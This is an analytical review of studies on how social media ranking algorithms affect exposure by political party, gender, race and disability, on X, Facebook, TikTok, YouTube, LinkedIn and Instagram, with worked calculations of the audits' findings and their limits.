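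The Meta experiments only tested switching ranking off. They found the same result as Gauthier and colleagues did for people who left the ranked feed, so the two studies don't contradict each other. If people on Facebook had already befriended or followed the accounts that ranking promoted, three months of chronological order might not undo its effects. Nobody has tested this explanation by switching ranking on for Facebook users who had never had it. The platforms also differ in other ways. For example, politics makes up a larger part of the conversation on X.

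### Deliberate favour, behaviour or audience

The studies of Twitter and X consistently found that ranking helped the right. This may be because the company deliberately favoured right-leaning accounts, because those accounts behaved in ways that earn engagement, or because the audience responded more strongly to them. More than one of these explanations could be true.

Musk's preferences can't explain the 2020 results, because he didn't own Twitter then. It is more plausible that Twitter deliberately favoured his own account, which reached nearly twice as many participants in the ranked feed as in the chronological feed in February 2023. The code that Twitter published the following month could label posts by Musk, by Democrats and by Republicans. According to *Rabble-Rousers*, Twitter probably used these labels only for testing and monitoring.

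Graham and his colleague Mark Andrejevic found that after Musk endorsed Trump on 13 July 2024, views of Musk's posts jumped by 138%, likes by 186% and reposts by 238%, far more than for other accounts. Right-leaning accounts also gained visibility compared with progressive ones.

The timing could indicate a change to the algorithm, but the endorsement came on the day someone tried to assassinate Trump, when interest in the election would have jumped anyway. The three figures also show that Musk's audience became more responsive. Likes per view rose by 20% (2.86 ÷ 2.38) and reposts per view by 42% (3.38 ÷ 2.38). If X had only shown his posts to more people, these rates should have stayed the same or fallen, because the extra viewers would probably have been less interested. Greater enthusiasm therefore seems to be part of the explanation, but X could also have boosted his posts, and the two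 effects can't be separated without a chronological baseline.

The evidence for behaviour is stronger. Gauthier and colleagues found that posts in ranked feeds had nearly five times as many likes and five times as many comments as posts in chronological feeds. Ranking promoted activists and demoted news outlets on both sides, as expected from a system that rewards engagement. This could benefit conservatives if more of their posts came from activists and fewer from news outlets.

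A rough calculation from the published shares suggests that the mix of account types explains only about a quarter of the gap between conservative and liberal amplification. It assumes that posts by conservative activists and news outlets are a subset of all conservative posts, and likewise for liberals. On that assumption, activists wrote 58% of the conservative posts in the chronological feed and 40% of the liberal ones. If ranking had amplified conservative activists, news outlets and other accounts each as much as their liberal counterparts, conservative amplification would have been 1.07. It was 1.17, compared with 1.03 for liberal posts. Differences in behaviour within each type, such as how much conflict accounts stir up, could explain more of the gap.

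One of the two versions of the audience explanation is that people who use ranked feeds lean further right than people who use chronological ones. Random assignment rules this out in the Twitter experiment, and comparing each person's own two feeds rules it out in the two studies from 2023.

The other possible explanation is that the ranking model learned from an audience that responds more to right-leaning posts. These studies can't rule this out, because such a model would promote those posts even to people who had never reacted to one. The gains among Democrats fit this explanation, but they would also fit a deliberate boost. Counts of likes and reposts are little help without view counts, as *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media* points out.

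X could use its own records to distinguish between the explanations. It could compare the rankings of left-leaning and right-leaning posts for which the model predicted the same responses from the same kind of viewer. If one side still ranked higher, something other than predicted engagement would be helping that side. If not, X could show viewers a random selection of posts from both sides and compare the predictions with what viewers did. Accurate predictions would point to the audience's response, while predictions that were too high for one side would point to an error in the model.

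### How old the measured algorithms are

| Source | Platform | Period measured | Age in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huszár and colleagues | Twitter | April to August 2020 | More than 6 years |
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram | September to December 2020 | About 6 years |
| *Rabble-Rousers* | Twitter | February 2023 | Nearly 4 years |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X | July to September 2023 | More than 3 years |
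| Graham | X | Final stages of the 2024 election | About 2 years |

All these measurements predate the ranking code that X published in 2026. The right gained in both 2020 and 2023, under different owners, so the pattern doesn't seem to depend on one version of the software. But X has changed its weights several times since August 2026, and a new weight on replies or a new discount for strangers' posts could widen, narrow or reverse the gap.

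The Facebook results become outdated even faster because the ranked feed in that experiment included temporary measures. Bagchi and colleagues found that the shift away from untrustworthy news lasted only until early March 2021. They also report that some Facebook employees claimed the company withdrew the measures to protect its growth.

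## Political groups on TikTok and YouTube, measured with automated accounts

The political studies of X, Facebook and Instagram could compare ranked feeds with chronological ones, but TikTok has no natural chronological feed for comparison. TikTok's software picks almost all the videos in its main feed, For You, mostly from people the user doesn't follow. A chronological feed of followed accounts would draw on a different set of videos, and it would be empty for a new user who follows nobody.

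Researchers train some automated accounts on Democratic videos and others on Republican videos, make both kinds behave the same way, and record what TikTok recommends. They then compare each account with its counterpart on the other side, rather than with an unranked feed.

This comparison can distinguish personalisation from a gap between groups. Suppose 80% of the political videos TikTok shows to each kind of account come from that account's own side. The feeds are then strongly personalised, but neither party has an advantage. If the figure is 82% for Republican accounts and 70% for Democratic accounts, the feeds are still personalised, but Republican videos also do better overall.

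### How the 2024 TikTok audit worked

Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, used this design from 30 April to 11 November 2024. Each week they created 21 new accounts with user ages between 22 and 24, each on its own phone. Software made the phones appear to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. In each state, three accounts got Democratic training and three got Republican training. Three more accounts in Georgia got no training.

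A trained account went through these steps in a week:

1. It watched up to 400 videos from eight channels that supported one party, for a minute each.
2. It did nothing for 24 hours.
3. It watched ten recommended videos an hour, for up to ten seconds each, regardless of what they were about.

The accounts treated all recommended videos alike, so differences between their feeds came from the training and not from how they reacted to recommendations. The researchers also matched the Democratic and Republican training channels by followers and total likes, so that neither side trained on much more popular channels.

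Of 567 weekly runs, 323 met the researchers' standards. Others failed for reasons such as TikTok suspending the account or a phone losing its connection. The researchers had planned to require at least 500 recommended videos per account but lowered the minimum to 150 because the accounts watched fewer than expected. They paired accounts with opposite training and counted the same number of recommendations for both.

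The 323 accounts received 284,093 recommendations, and transcripts were available for 26% of them. A majority vote of three language models determined whether each transcript was political and whether it supported or attacked either party. Three students labelled 500 transcripts by hand to test the models. Videos without transcripts were less often political, but the political ones in a sample that students watched had a similar mix of parties to those with transcripts.

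### The size of the skew

Republican-trained accounts got about 11.5 percentage points more content from their own side than Democratic-trained accounts, which got about 7.5 points more from the other side. Ibrahim and colleagues report these figures as percentages, but the figures are consistent with the paper's overall skew of about 0.2 only if they are percentage points.

An account's score is the Republican share of its political videos minus the Democratic share. For example, a Democratic account that gets 60% from its own side and 17% from the other, with the rest neutral, would score 0.17 − 0.60 = −0.43. A Republican account that gets 71.5% from its own side and 9.5% from the other would score 0.715 − 0.095 = 0.62. If TikTok treated the two sides symmetrically, the scores would add up to zero, but in this example they add up to 0.19.

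Attacks on the viewer's own party account for most of the difference in content from the other side:

| Content from the other side | Accounts with Democratic training | Accounts with Republican training |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the other party | 2.9% | 2.3% |
| Attacks on the account's own party | 14.2% | 5.8% |
| **Total** | **17.1%** | **8.1%** |

Attacks make up 8.4 points of the 9-point difference between the two totals. Content from the other side was concentrated in immigration, crime and foreign policy for Democratic accounts, and in abortion for Republican accounts.

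Dolan (2026), in *TikTok disproportionately served anti-Democratic videos during the 2024 election, study finds*, says that users tended to see more conservative than liberal material whatever their initial interests. But Democratic-trained accounts still saw more Democratic than Republican videos. As the election approached, both Democratic-trained and Republican-trained accounts received increasing amounts of content from their own side, although the channels used to train them stayed largely the same.

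The skew also doesn't show which party got more exposure on TikTok as a whole, because that depends on who uses the platform too. If the videos missing from the table all favour the account's own side, Republican videos make up 17.1% of the partisan videos shown to Democrats and 91.9% of those shown to Republicans. Republican videos would then get 54.5% of all partisan exposure if there were equal numbers of Democratic and Republican users, and 47% if 60% of these users were Democrats.

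The researchers also surveyed 1,008 American TikTok users. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to report that their feeds had shifted towards their own party. This fits the audit but supports it only weakly, because the questions asked about change from March 2024 "to today". That period included the months after Trump's victory, when pro-Trump videos may have become more common for other reasons. The sample also had more Republicans (55%) than Democrats (31%).

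### Engagement, supply and training

The skew appeared in all three states, so it is unlikely to be a fluke of a few accounts, but its cause is much less certain.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether the skew arose because Republican videos attracted more engagement. They simulated feeds that drew videos at random but favored those with more likes, comments or views, or from accounts with more followers. None of the dozens of versions produced a skew as large as the real one, and many leaned Democratic because Democratic videos scored higher on most measures. Republican videos had an advantage on a few measures, but the researchers estimated that even the largest advantage would have to be 9.4 times as large to explain the skew.

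These simulations rule out less than they seem to, because they assigned exposure in proportion to engagement. For example, if Republican videos had 5% more likes, they would get about 51% of the places. A feed that shows only the highest-scoring videos can magnify such a difference, as in the earlier example where a small gap in average score gave one group 61% of the places.

The simulations also used totals for all viewers, whereas TikTok predicts how each viewer will respond. Suppose Republicans finish 60% of Republican videos and Democrats finish 50% of Democratic ones. A system that predicts watch time would then be more likely to show Republicans videos from their own side than to show Democrats videos from theirs, even if both sides' videos had the same number of likes. TikTok doesn't publish watch time, so outsiders can't test this.

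A sample of comments did not support another possible explanation, that Democrats react more to Republican videos than Republicans do to Democratic ones, which could lead the system to show Democrats more Republican videos. In the sample, Republicans wrote 12.9% of the comments on Democratic videos, and Democrats wrote 8.5% of those on Republican videos. This difference is in the opposite direction and could be due to chance.

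Republicans may also have supplied more of the videos that TikTok could recommend. An earlier version of the study, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), identified 75 Republican and 56 Democratic channels, so 57% were Republican. If TikTok took half of each account's partisan videos from the account's own side and half from a common pool that was 57% Republican, Republican accounts would get 78.5% (50 + 28.5) from their own side and Democratic accounts would get 71.5% (50 + 21.5). Applying this same rule to every account would produce a skew of 0.14, scored as above.

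That example shows only that supply could matter. The researchers found the channels through videos that TikTok had recommended, so the number of channels they found doesn't measure everything on the platform. The larger Republican channels had also published fewer videos than the Democratic ones.

The training wasn't perfectly balanced either. Of the 12 Democratic channels, 8 belonged to officeholders, while the Republican ones belonged more often to independent creators. If TikTok groups users by the type of creator they watch, it may have treated the Democratic accounts as people interested in official politics and the Republican accounts as fans of political influencers. Training some accounts only on independent creators from both parties, and others only on officeholders from both, would test this.

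Yasir Zaki, one of the researchers, told Dolan that "our study documents a pattern in outcomes, not intent".

### News, gaming and food

Other TikTok audits are more informative about personalisation than about gaps between parties. *Exposure to news and political content on TikTok* (Ge, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) used about 200 automated accounts around the same election, and these accounts saw 217,064 different videos. Even accounts that engaged only with news and politics averaged fewer than 0.3 news videos and 1.6 other political videos per session. *How candidates evoke identity and issues on TikTok* (2025), which also used about 200 accounts, found that accounts following more news channels saw more campaign posts.

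If real users see as little politics as these accounts did, the partisan skew affects few videos per person. For someone who sees 20 political videos in a week, a difference of 11.5 percentage points is about two videos. Across millions of users, that could still be a large difference in the parties' exposure.

Ge and colleagues did find that ordinary users' posts made up far more of the election content TikTok recommended than news organisations' posts did. X's ranked feed also reduced the share of posts from news outlets, but on X researchers could compare the ranked feed with a chronological one. On TikTok, news organisations may get less exposure partly because they post fewer videos in total than millions of ordinary users.

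In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly TikTok adapts to a user's interests. They ran 42 automated accounts that simulated an interest in gaming, food or both. Each account liked and rewatched videos that matched its interests and followed their creators. It skipped other videos after playing 5% to 10% of them. TikTok usually began recommending many more matching videos within the first 200 videos an account watched. Over the whole experiment, gaming videos made up 67% of what gaming accounts saw, and food videos made up 52% of what food accounts saw.

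TikTok removed the accounts with no particular interest, so the researchers had to use other baselines. One was the share of food videos in the feeds of gaming accounts. In five of these accounts, it ranged from 2.3% to 3.6%, which gives an amplification of about 15 to 22 for the food accounts. But gaming videos filled more than half of those feeds and left less room for food. Food made up 5.6% to 8.0% of the non-gaming videos, and using that share as the baseline lowers the amplification to about 7 to 9.

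TikTok showed much more gaming than food (an estimated 49% against 18%) to accounts that were interested in both topics and reacted to them in the same way. It may have had more gaming videos to offer or found them easier to recognise. The study compared topics, not groups of people, but a similar imbalance could affect groups that post about different things.

Accounts that saw more matching videos also saw less varied hashtags, measured as distinct hashtags divided by all hashtags. The correlation was −0.92 for gaming, −0.80 for food and −0.71 for both. The journal version, *Dynamics of algorithmic content amplification on TikTok* (2026), reports the same pattern. Some of this correlation is expected because videos about one topic share hashtags. The ratio also falls as an account watches more videos, and some accounts watched far more than others.

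Personalisation may help less popular creators. As the share of matching videos rose, the videos had fewer likes on average. A personalised feed can show videos on an obscure subject to the few people interested in it, which gives the creators an audience they would not get from a list of the most popular videos. Whether this helps a minority depends on whether the system recognises the group's interests as well as it recognises an interest in gaming.

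### Preferences and recommendations on YouTube

YouTube users have more control than TikTok users over what they watch next, so their viewing history reflects both their own choices and the recommendations. *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* trained more than 100,000 automated accounts on videos from five political positions, from very left to very right. It then recorded their homepages and followed the "up next" recommendations, much as autoplay does. This method shows where recommendations lead someone who accepts all of them, but not how they change what a person with preferences watches.

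A method called counterfactual bots can separate the effect of recommendations from that of a person's own choices. One automated account copies what a real person watched. A second starts with the same history but then only follows recommendations. Suppose that over the next 100 videos, the person watches 40 partisan ones and the second account watches 30. The person's choices then added ten partisan videos to what recommendations alone would have provided. If the second account watched 50 instead, the recommendations would have been more partisan than the person's own viewing.

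A 2024 study by Hosseinmardi and colleagues used counterfactual bots on YouTube. Ibrahim and colleagues cite it among experiments suggesting that people's own choices often matter more than algorithms. These results concern how partisan each person's viewing becomes. A recommender could leave average partisanship unchanged while still favouring one party, for example by making Democrats' viewing less partisan and Republicans' viewing more so.

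*Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* cites an earlier study by the same team, which reported in 2023 that YouTube's American political recommendations skewed left. Recommendation systems therefore don't inevitably skew right. But the two studies covered different years as well as different platforms, so comparing them can't show which difference reversed the direction.

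YouTube Shorts, the platform's short-video feed, works more like TikTok. Cakmak, Agarwal and Poudel (2025), in *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts*, opened each of 4,542 starting videos in a browser with no history and scrolled through the next 50 recommendations. They did this three times, watching each video for 3 seconds in one run, 15 seconds in another and up to a minute in the third. When the starting video was about the South China Sea dispute or Taiwan's 2024 election, almost nothing from the first recommendation on was relevant to that subject, and entertainment soon dominated. This was true for all three watch times.

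Cakmak and colleagues call this shift from politics to entertainment algorithmic bias, but if most Shorts are entertainment, a random feed would be mostly entertainment too. One political video is also a weaker sign of interest than the 400 used to train the TikTok accounts. The audit suggests that new viewers of Shorts quickly see less political content, but it didn't compare political parties.

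### What automated accounts miss

In the partisan TikTok audit, an account with Democratic training watched an attack on Democrats for as long as any other recommended video. A real Democrat might skip the video, which could reduce the skew over time, or watch it angrily to the end, which could increase the skew. The accounts were also only a week old, so the results may not apply to people who have used TikTok for years.

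Users can also press a button to tell TikTok they are not interested in a video. Northeastern University (2026) reports that, in tests, using the button generally reduced unwanted videos more than swiping past them did. But some topics returned after the accounts stopped using it, and cooking returned especially quickly.

Real viewing histories avoid the artificial behaviour of automated accounts, but they reflect both people's choices and the algorithm's. NYU's *What's in your TikTok feed?* reports that men were 12.5% more likely than women to see videos of Trump. Damon McCoy, who helps run the project that collected the data, said it was unclear how much of such differences came from algorithms and how much from what people wanted.

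### TikTok findings that did not replicate

Even a sound audit may soon be out of date. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat two earlier audits, by Boeker and Urman (2022) and Vombatkere and colleagues (2024), using data they collected in January and February 2025.

| | Earlier audits | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest influence on the feed | Following accounts | Watching videos for longer |
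| Effect of watching more than 75% of a video | Little extra effect | Strong effect at four times the video's length |
| Similarity between feeds of accounts that behave identically | 35% | About 10% |
| Share of videos that match the account's interests | 30% to 50% | About 36% |

Only the finding in the last row held up.

TikTok had probably changed, but that isn't the only explanation. The earlier audits had incomplete or missing code, so Mosnar and colleagues had to reconstruct parts of them. One earlier audit had used a sports event that was long over, so they had to choose other interests. They also found that some of the original accounts had spent less time watching videos that matched their interests than watching other videos, which could have hidden the effect of watching.

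In the new audit, the researchers requested their accounts' data from TikTok and found that most of the likes and follows they had made through the website were missing. TikTok may have ignored these actions, which would make following look less important than it is. If the same happened to Baumann and colleagues, whose accounts also used the website, rewatching may have produced most of the personalisation they measured. The partisan audit doesn't have this problem because its accounts used the phone app and signalled their interests only by watching.

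The measured effect of an account's location on its feed also depended on how Mosnar and colleagues compared videos. The effect was strong when they compared all the hashtags of two videos, but much weaker when they counted videos as similar if they shared a single hashtag. Two accounts that behave identically can get very different feeds, so comparing one Democratic account with one Republican account would be weak evidence of a partisan difference. The partisan audit reduced this noise by averaging over hundreds of runs.

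The partisan skew was measured in 2024, and a change in TikTok's software or in the supply of political videos could have removed or reversed it since. Ibrahim and colleagues have published their code and data, so others don't have to reconstruct the method. But TikTok stepped up its detection of automated accounts after 11 November 2024, which ended their data collection and would make the audit harder to repeat.

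## Evidence on gender and race

Most of the political studies compare either a ranked feed with a chronological one or automated accounts that differ only in their training. Studies of gender and race rarely make either comparison. Many count followers, likes or income because they have no data on exposure, and others rely on what creators noticed about their own posts. The evidence comes in four kinds, which support different conclusions.

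| Kind of evidence | Example | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed gap | Men among Twitter's most-followed users had more followers than women | Attention was unequal between groups | The cause |
| Test of a ranking system | Audit of LinkedIn's recruiter search | The ranking missed a stated standard | Whether the company's other rankings do too |
| Admitted rule | TikTok's limits on videos by disabled people | The company reduced exposure deliberately | How much exposure the group lost |
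| Creators' reports | Women who changed their gender on LinkedIn | Which explanations deserve a test | Whether gender made the difference |

### Followers on Twitter in 2015

*Twitter's Glass Ceiling* (Nilizadeh, Groggel and colleagues, 2016) studied 94,645 Twitter users who were active in February 2015. About 26,000 appeared to be men and 25,000 appeared to be women, based on their first names and profile pictures. The median woman had 200 followers, and the median man had 163.

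The researchers then split users into quarters by number of followers and compared men and women whose accounts were similar in age, activity and topics. In the top quarter, men had 2.24 times as many followers as women. In the other three quarters, women had between 1% and 7% more followers than men. When the researchers split users by number of retweets instead, men in the top quarter had 1.16 times as many retweets as women. Women appeared on more of the lists that users make to organise accounts than men did.

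Part of this pattern comes from the method. Everyone in a lower quarter has a similar number of followers by definition, so a large gap can only appear in the top quarter, which has no upper limit. One account in the sample had 42 million followers, and a few male celebrities could greatly raise the men's average. Nilizadeh and colleagues suggest that people who were already famous may have brought an offline inequality to Twitter.

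Twitter only introduced the ranked feed in 2016, so it can't have caused this gap. The study didn't test whether account suggestions contributed, but they could have, because Twitter had offered them since 2010 and simulated suggestions made women less visible in the Instagram glass ceiling data.

### Identical posts and changed profiles on LinkedIn

In 2025, two entrepreneurs, Cindy Gallop and Jane Evans, noticed that their posts on LinkedIn, a professional network, were reaching far fewer people. Evans, in *Calling for Fair Visibility for All on LinkedIn*, a petition, calls the drop "catastrophic". They asked two men to publish the same content at the same time as they did. The two women had more than 154,000 followers between them and the men had 9,400, according to TechFinitive. Gallop's post reached 801 people, while one of the men reached 10,408, which was more than his number of followers,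 as Davis (2025) reports in *OK, what's going on with LinkedIn's algo?*

Although the text was the same, differences in the authors' histories may have mattered, as in the Bluesky audit. Gallop had used LinkedIn for 20 years, and many of her followers may have stopped visiting the site or responding to her. With only two people on each side, such differences between accounts don't average out.

Other women joined in under the hashtag #WearthePants and changed their profiles to look like men's. Each woman compares her reach with her own earlier reach, which removes the differences between accounts. The table gives results from Davis, Telford's *Why women on LinkedIn are masquerading as men* (2025), and Sifted's *What women 'bro-coding' their LinkedIn profiles says about Europe's tech industry* (2025).

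| Person | What she changed | Impressions (times shown) afterwards, relative to before |
|---|---|---|
| Chelsea Ranger | Listed gender only | 10.1 times |
| Kamales Lardi | Listed gender | 5.2 times |
| Marilynn Joyner | Listed gender | 3.4 times |
| Megan Cornish | Pronouns and the wording of her profile and posts | 4 times |
| "Michelle" (not her real name) | Listed gender, name and tone | 3 times |
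| Rachel Maron | Pronouns, then listed gender | Over 200 times, for reposted content |
| Cass Cooper | Apparent gender and race | Fell |

When Cooper, who is Black, presented herself as a white man, her reach fell. It was even lower when she then presented herself as a Black man. Telford also looked through hundreds of posts and comments about the trend and found women and men who had seen no meaningful change.

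### Why the changes do not isolate gender

Several of these women changed more than their gender. Cornish asked ChatGPT to make her writing more "male coded", and it replaced words such as "communicator" with language about "driving ethical growth". Michelle wrote more simply and directly during her week as "Michael". Davis adds that some participants were posting after a long break, and that joining a viral trend can raise engagement.

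Engagement per impression fell for Michelle but rose for Ranger, so a single explanation may not cover both changes. Michelle's impressions tripled while her engagement rose by only 27%, so her engagement per impression fell by 58% (1.27 ÷ 3 = 0.42). Ranger's engagement grew slightly more than her impressions, so her rate rose by 18%.

Reach also varies a lot when nobody changes anything. Carta's *Creating LinkedIn Content Right Now Is Weird* describes two recent posts, one with 28,873 impressions and the other with 181,026. The second had more than six times the impressions of the first but fewer likes, comments and reposts.

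Chance alone could produce large rises in reach. Suppose an account's weekly impressions follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and stay within a factor of two of their usual level about two thirds of the time. Impressions would then at least triple from one week to the next about 13% of the time. If 1,000 women changed their listed gender and it had no effect, about 130 would still see their reach at least triple, and about nine would see a rise at least as large as Ranger's. Just as many would see equally large falls, but they would have less reason to write about them.

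People are also more likely to try something new after a bad week. If a woman's impressions fall from their usual 1,000 to 400, then return to normal after she changes her profile, she will see a rise of 150%. Mathrubhumi describes a test in which a reporter from the news agency AFP compared her posts only with those of the week before. A weak first week could explain her result.

### What LinkedIn's reply covers

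LinkedIn's head of responsible AI, Sakshi Jain, replied that its systems don't use age, race or gender as a signal to decide how visible a post is. Jain also said that LinkedIn's teams had tested some of the disputed posts and found that gender and pronouns had not influenced their distribution. The reply, which Social Media Today quotes at length in *Does LinkedIn's algorithm promote male profiles over female?*, included no figures.

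Ranger's case bears most directly on the first claim. She kept her name, pronouns and photo, so prejudice among viewers who saw her profile can't explain the rise. One account isn't enough to tell whether LinkedIn's software responded to the setting, which the company denies, or something unrelated changed at the same time.

Even if the company's statement is true, the feed could still disadvantage women through proxies for gender or viewers' past responses. Malin Frithiofsson, who runs a Swedish company, doubts that LinkedIn's code contains a rule like "if female < promote less". In a post that SpaceDaily quotes, Frithiofsson points instead to data, feedback loops and norms about how professionals should sound.

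According to MIT Technology Review (2021), LinkedIn's job recommendations disadvantaged women because they adapted to differences in how men and women behaved on the site. The system could recommend more senior jobs to one of two equally qualified groups. In 2018 LinkedIn introduced a separate algorithm to counteract this.

Whether LinkedIn finds a gap also depends on its definition of fairness. *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (2023) uses predictive parity for a feature that recommends profiles. This standard requires that the same score mean the same chance of a response for men and women. Suppose viewers like 5% of men's posts and 4% of equally good posts by women. A model that predicts both rates correctly meets the standard but ranks the women's posts lower.

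Jain said LinkedIn also checks whether its feed systematically ranks one group lower than another, and whether women see more irrelevant posts than men. The irrelevant-post check concerns readers, so it can't reveal a gap between authors. The ranking check could, but how to interpret its results depends on which posts LinkedIn treats as comparable. If it compares posts with the same predicted engagement, it will miss any gap that the predictions create.

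### What a randomised test would hold fixed

Researchers could test whether the listed gender affects reach by recruiting volunteers to list their accounts as male for one week and female for another, in random order. Each volunteer would keep the same name, photo, pronouns, writing style and posting schedule, and the researchers would publish every result. With the weekly variation assumed above, about 20 accounts would usually be enough to detect a doubling of reach, but detecting a 10% difference would take more than 800. Even a small test would probably detect effects as large as those in the table.

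Testing the effect of an author's apparent gender requires matched posts. Researchers could create new LinkedIn accounts and randomly assign them men's or women's names and photos, while keeping the stated job, connections, posts and publication times the same. Existing accounts would work less well because followers already know the owner and LinkedIn has a record of how people responded to past posts.

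Researchers would also record how often the platform showed each post before anyone reacted to it, to separate the ranking system's effect from that of viewers' reactions. Neither test would detect a penalty for topics or phrasing more common among women, because the posts would be identical. To detect such a penalty, researchers would also have to vary the wording at random.

A new test would measure a different system from the one in the 2025 dispute. LinkedIn has since announced a feed ranking built on large language models, Social Media Today reports. Hutchinson (2026), in *LinkedIn explains its improved content recommendation system*, describes another model that finds posts by people a member doesn't follow. According to Makhana Mornings' *LinkedIn's AI can find posts beyond your network* (2026), this model matches posts to the member's role, skills and education, and considers only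 posts that an unconnected member has already liked, commented on or shared.

Such a low threshold does little to widen a gap. If 20 strangers see each post, and they like 5% of men's posts and 4% of women's, about 64% of the men's posts and 56% of the women's get at least one like. The women's posts are only 13% less likely to qualify, even though their like rate is 20% lower. The threshold of nine likes in the earlier test-audience example widened the gap.

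### The audit of LinkedIn's recruiter search

Outside researchers have tested a different LinkedIn product, Talent Search, which ranks job candidates for recruiters. The results can't settle the dispute about the feed because Talent Search doesn't rank posts. However, LinkedIn has published a standard for Talent Search's rankings, so others can check whether they meet it.

*Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes a LinkedIn system for ranking candidates in search results. If 40% of the candidates who match a search are women, about 40% of the list should be women at every cutoff, for example four of the top 10 and ten of the top 25. The system fills each place with the best-scoring candidate from the group furthest below its share. LinkedIn therefore used gender in this ranking to reduce a gap, a correction that a feed can't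 make if it ignores gender.

LinkedIn measures the remaining gap as:

skew = ln(group's share of the top *k* ÷ group's share of all matching candidates)

LinkedIn reported that the average skew of the worse-off gender in the top 100 improved from −0.259 to −0.011, where 0 means that a group has exactly its proportional share. The worse-off gender therefore went from about 77% of its proportional share to about 99%.

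Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2026), in *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, tested this from outside the company. Between December 2024 and May 2025, they collected the rankings of about 26,000 candidates in 78 searches. For their main analysis, they based searches on real job adverts and narrowed each one until they could collect all its results. They inferred gender from first names, and these inferences matched their manual labels for 95% of 5,700 profiles.

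In nearly every search, women had a smaller share of the top 25 than of the full list. The gap had almost disappeared by about rank 75. In 12 searches with hardly any missing candidates, the skew against women was significantly worse than LinkedIn's figure of −0.011 at the end of each of the first four pages. Recruiters see 25 candidates per page, so women were scarcest on the first page, which probably gets the most attention.

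Some imbalance is unavoidable near the top of a ranking, since a list of three people can't be exactly 40% women. Behzad and colleagues subtracted the smallest possible imbalance at each rank and still found too few women in the highest ranks.

The researchers also repeated searches over five days. Women in the top 25 or top 50 results on the first day were about 7 percentage points more likely than men to have dropped out of those results later. The researchers couldn't tell whether people dropped out because they had found a job or because LinkedIn had reordered the list.

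The audit shows these lists did not meet LinkedIn's published standard. It doesn't show that women ranked below equally qualified men, because the standard compares only the numbers of men and women. LinkedIn's scores also include the predicted chance that a candidate will answer the recruiter, and LinkedIn may have changed the system since 2019. The researchers used a cheaper version of the recruiter tool, which shows only candidates within three connections of the user. Random mistakes in guessing gender are a less likely explanation because they would occur throughout the list, not just at the top.

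### Which pictures Instagram showed

*Undress or fail* (Kayser-Bril, 2020), a report for the research and advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch, measured exposure in Instagram feeds but compared types of pictures rather than men with women. Twenty-six volunteers followed some of 37 professional creators and installed a browser extension that recorded the posts at the top of their feeds. Posts with women in bikinis or underwear were 54% more likely to appear than their share of the creators' posts would suggest, and posts with bare-chested men were 28% more likely.

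A methods note by Schacht (2020), also titled *Undress or fail*, gives counts from a slightly different version of the data. The creators' 244 posts with women in bikinis or underwear appeared 609 times, or about 2.5 times each, while their other 1,587 posts appeared 2,315 times, or about 1.5 times each. If this difference applied equally to everyone, a woman who posted no such pictures would get about 40% fewer appearances per post than one who posted only such pictures.

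The note also compares creators by gender, using a broader category of sexually suggestive images. These were over-represented by 23% among posts by women and by 38% among posts by men. The study therefore provides no evidence that Instagram favored such images only when women posted them, and it doesn't report which gender got more exposure overall.

The sample was also weak, since a few volunteers supplied much of the data. About a third of the volunteers with enough data did not show the overall pattern. The significance test treated repeat appearances of the same post as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Without a chronological baseline, the study can't rule out that the pictures appeared more often because of when creators posted them or when volunteers opened Instagram.

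Facebook, which owned Instagram, called the research flawed and said that the feed depends on what users have shown an interest in. A feed that works this way could still produce the pattern, because a system that predicts engagement will promote pictures of bodies if people linger on them, even without a rule about swimwear.

Creators also complain that Instagram restricts pictures that show too much skin. *'Sexy jail' and performative transparency* (Are, 2026) surveyed 100 people who post pole dancing about Instagram's tools for finding out about these restrictions and appealing them. Such a survey can show how creators experience the rules but can't measure how many views they lost.

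### TikTok's limits on disabled, queer and fat creators

There is direct evidence that TikTok deliberately reduced some people's exposure. For *TikTok curbed reach for people with disabilities*, Köver and Reuter (2019) obtained internal moderation rules and spoke to a source at the company. The rules required moderators to mark videos by people they thought vulnerable to bullying, and gave facial disfigurement, autism and Down syndrome as examples. Moderators had about half a minute on average to decide.

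TikTok marked some videos "Risk 4", which made them visible only in the country where their creators had uploaded them. For a German user, this cut the potential audience from about a billion people to 5.5 million. A stricter mark, "Auto R", removed a video from the For You feed once it passed a certain number of views. TikTok also kept a list of 24 "special users" whose videos got this stricter mark automatically. Some had posted about a disability, others were fat, and many displayed a rainbow flag or described themselves as lesbian, gay or non-binary.

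A cap on views per video can remove most of a creator's views even though it affects few videos. Suppose nine of a creator's ten videos would get 500 views each and the tenth would get 100,000. A cap of 10,000 affects only the tenth video but reduces the total from 104,500 views to 14,500, a loss of 86%.

TikTok told Köver and Reuter that the rules were an early attempt to prevent bullying and "not the right approach", and that it had replaced them. The Guardian's *TikTok admits censoring certain users' videos to stop bullying* (2019) also reported the admission. The documents show that the rules applied until at least September 2019. Because TikTok set the rules and acknowledged them, researchers don't need to infer the cause from a gap in views. But the documents don't include the number of videos TikTok restricted, and they contain nothing about race.

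### Black creators

For *Honestly, I Think TikTok has a Vendetta Against Black Creators*, Harris, Johnson and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 Black creators in 2022. The creators described harassment, trouble earning money and unexplained moderation, and they believed that TikTok's feed filtered out content from marginalised groups. Harris and colleagues say they studied perceptions because they had limited ability to examine the algorithm itself. Twelve interviews can show what problems creators encounter, but not how common those problems are or whether white creators have them less often.

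In June 2020, TikTok apologised to Black creators who "felt unsafe, unsupported, or suppressed". Unlike in its statement about bullying, the company didn't acknowledge any rule that had reduced their reach.

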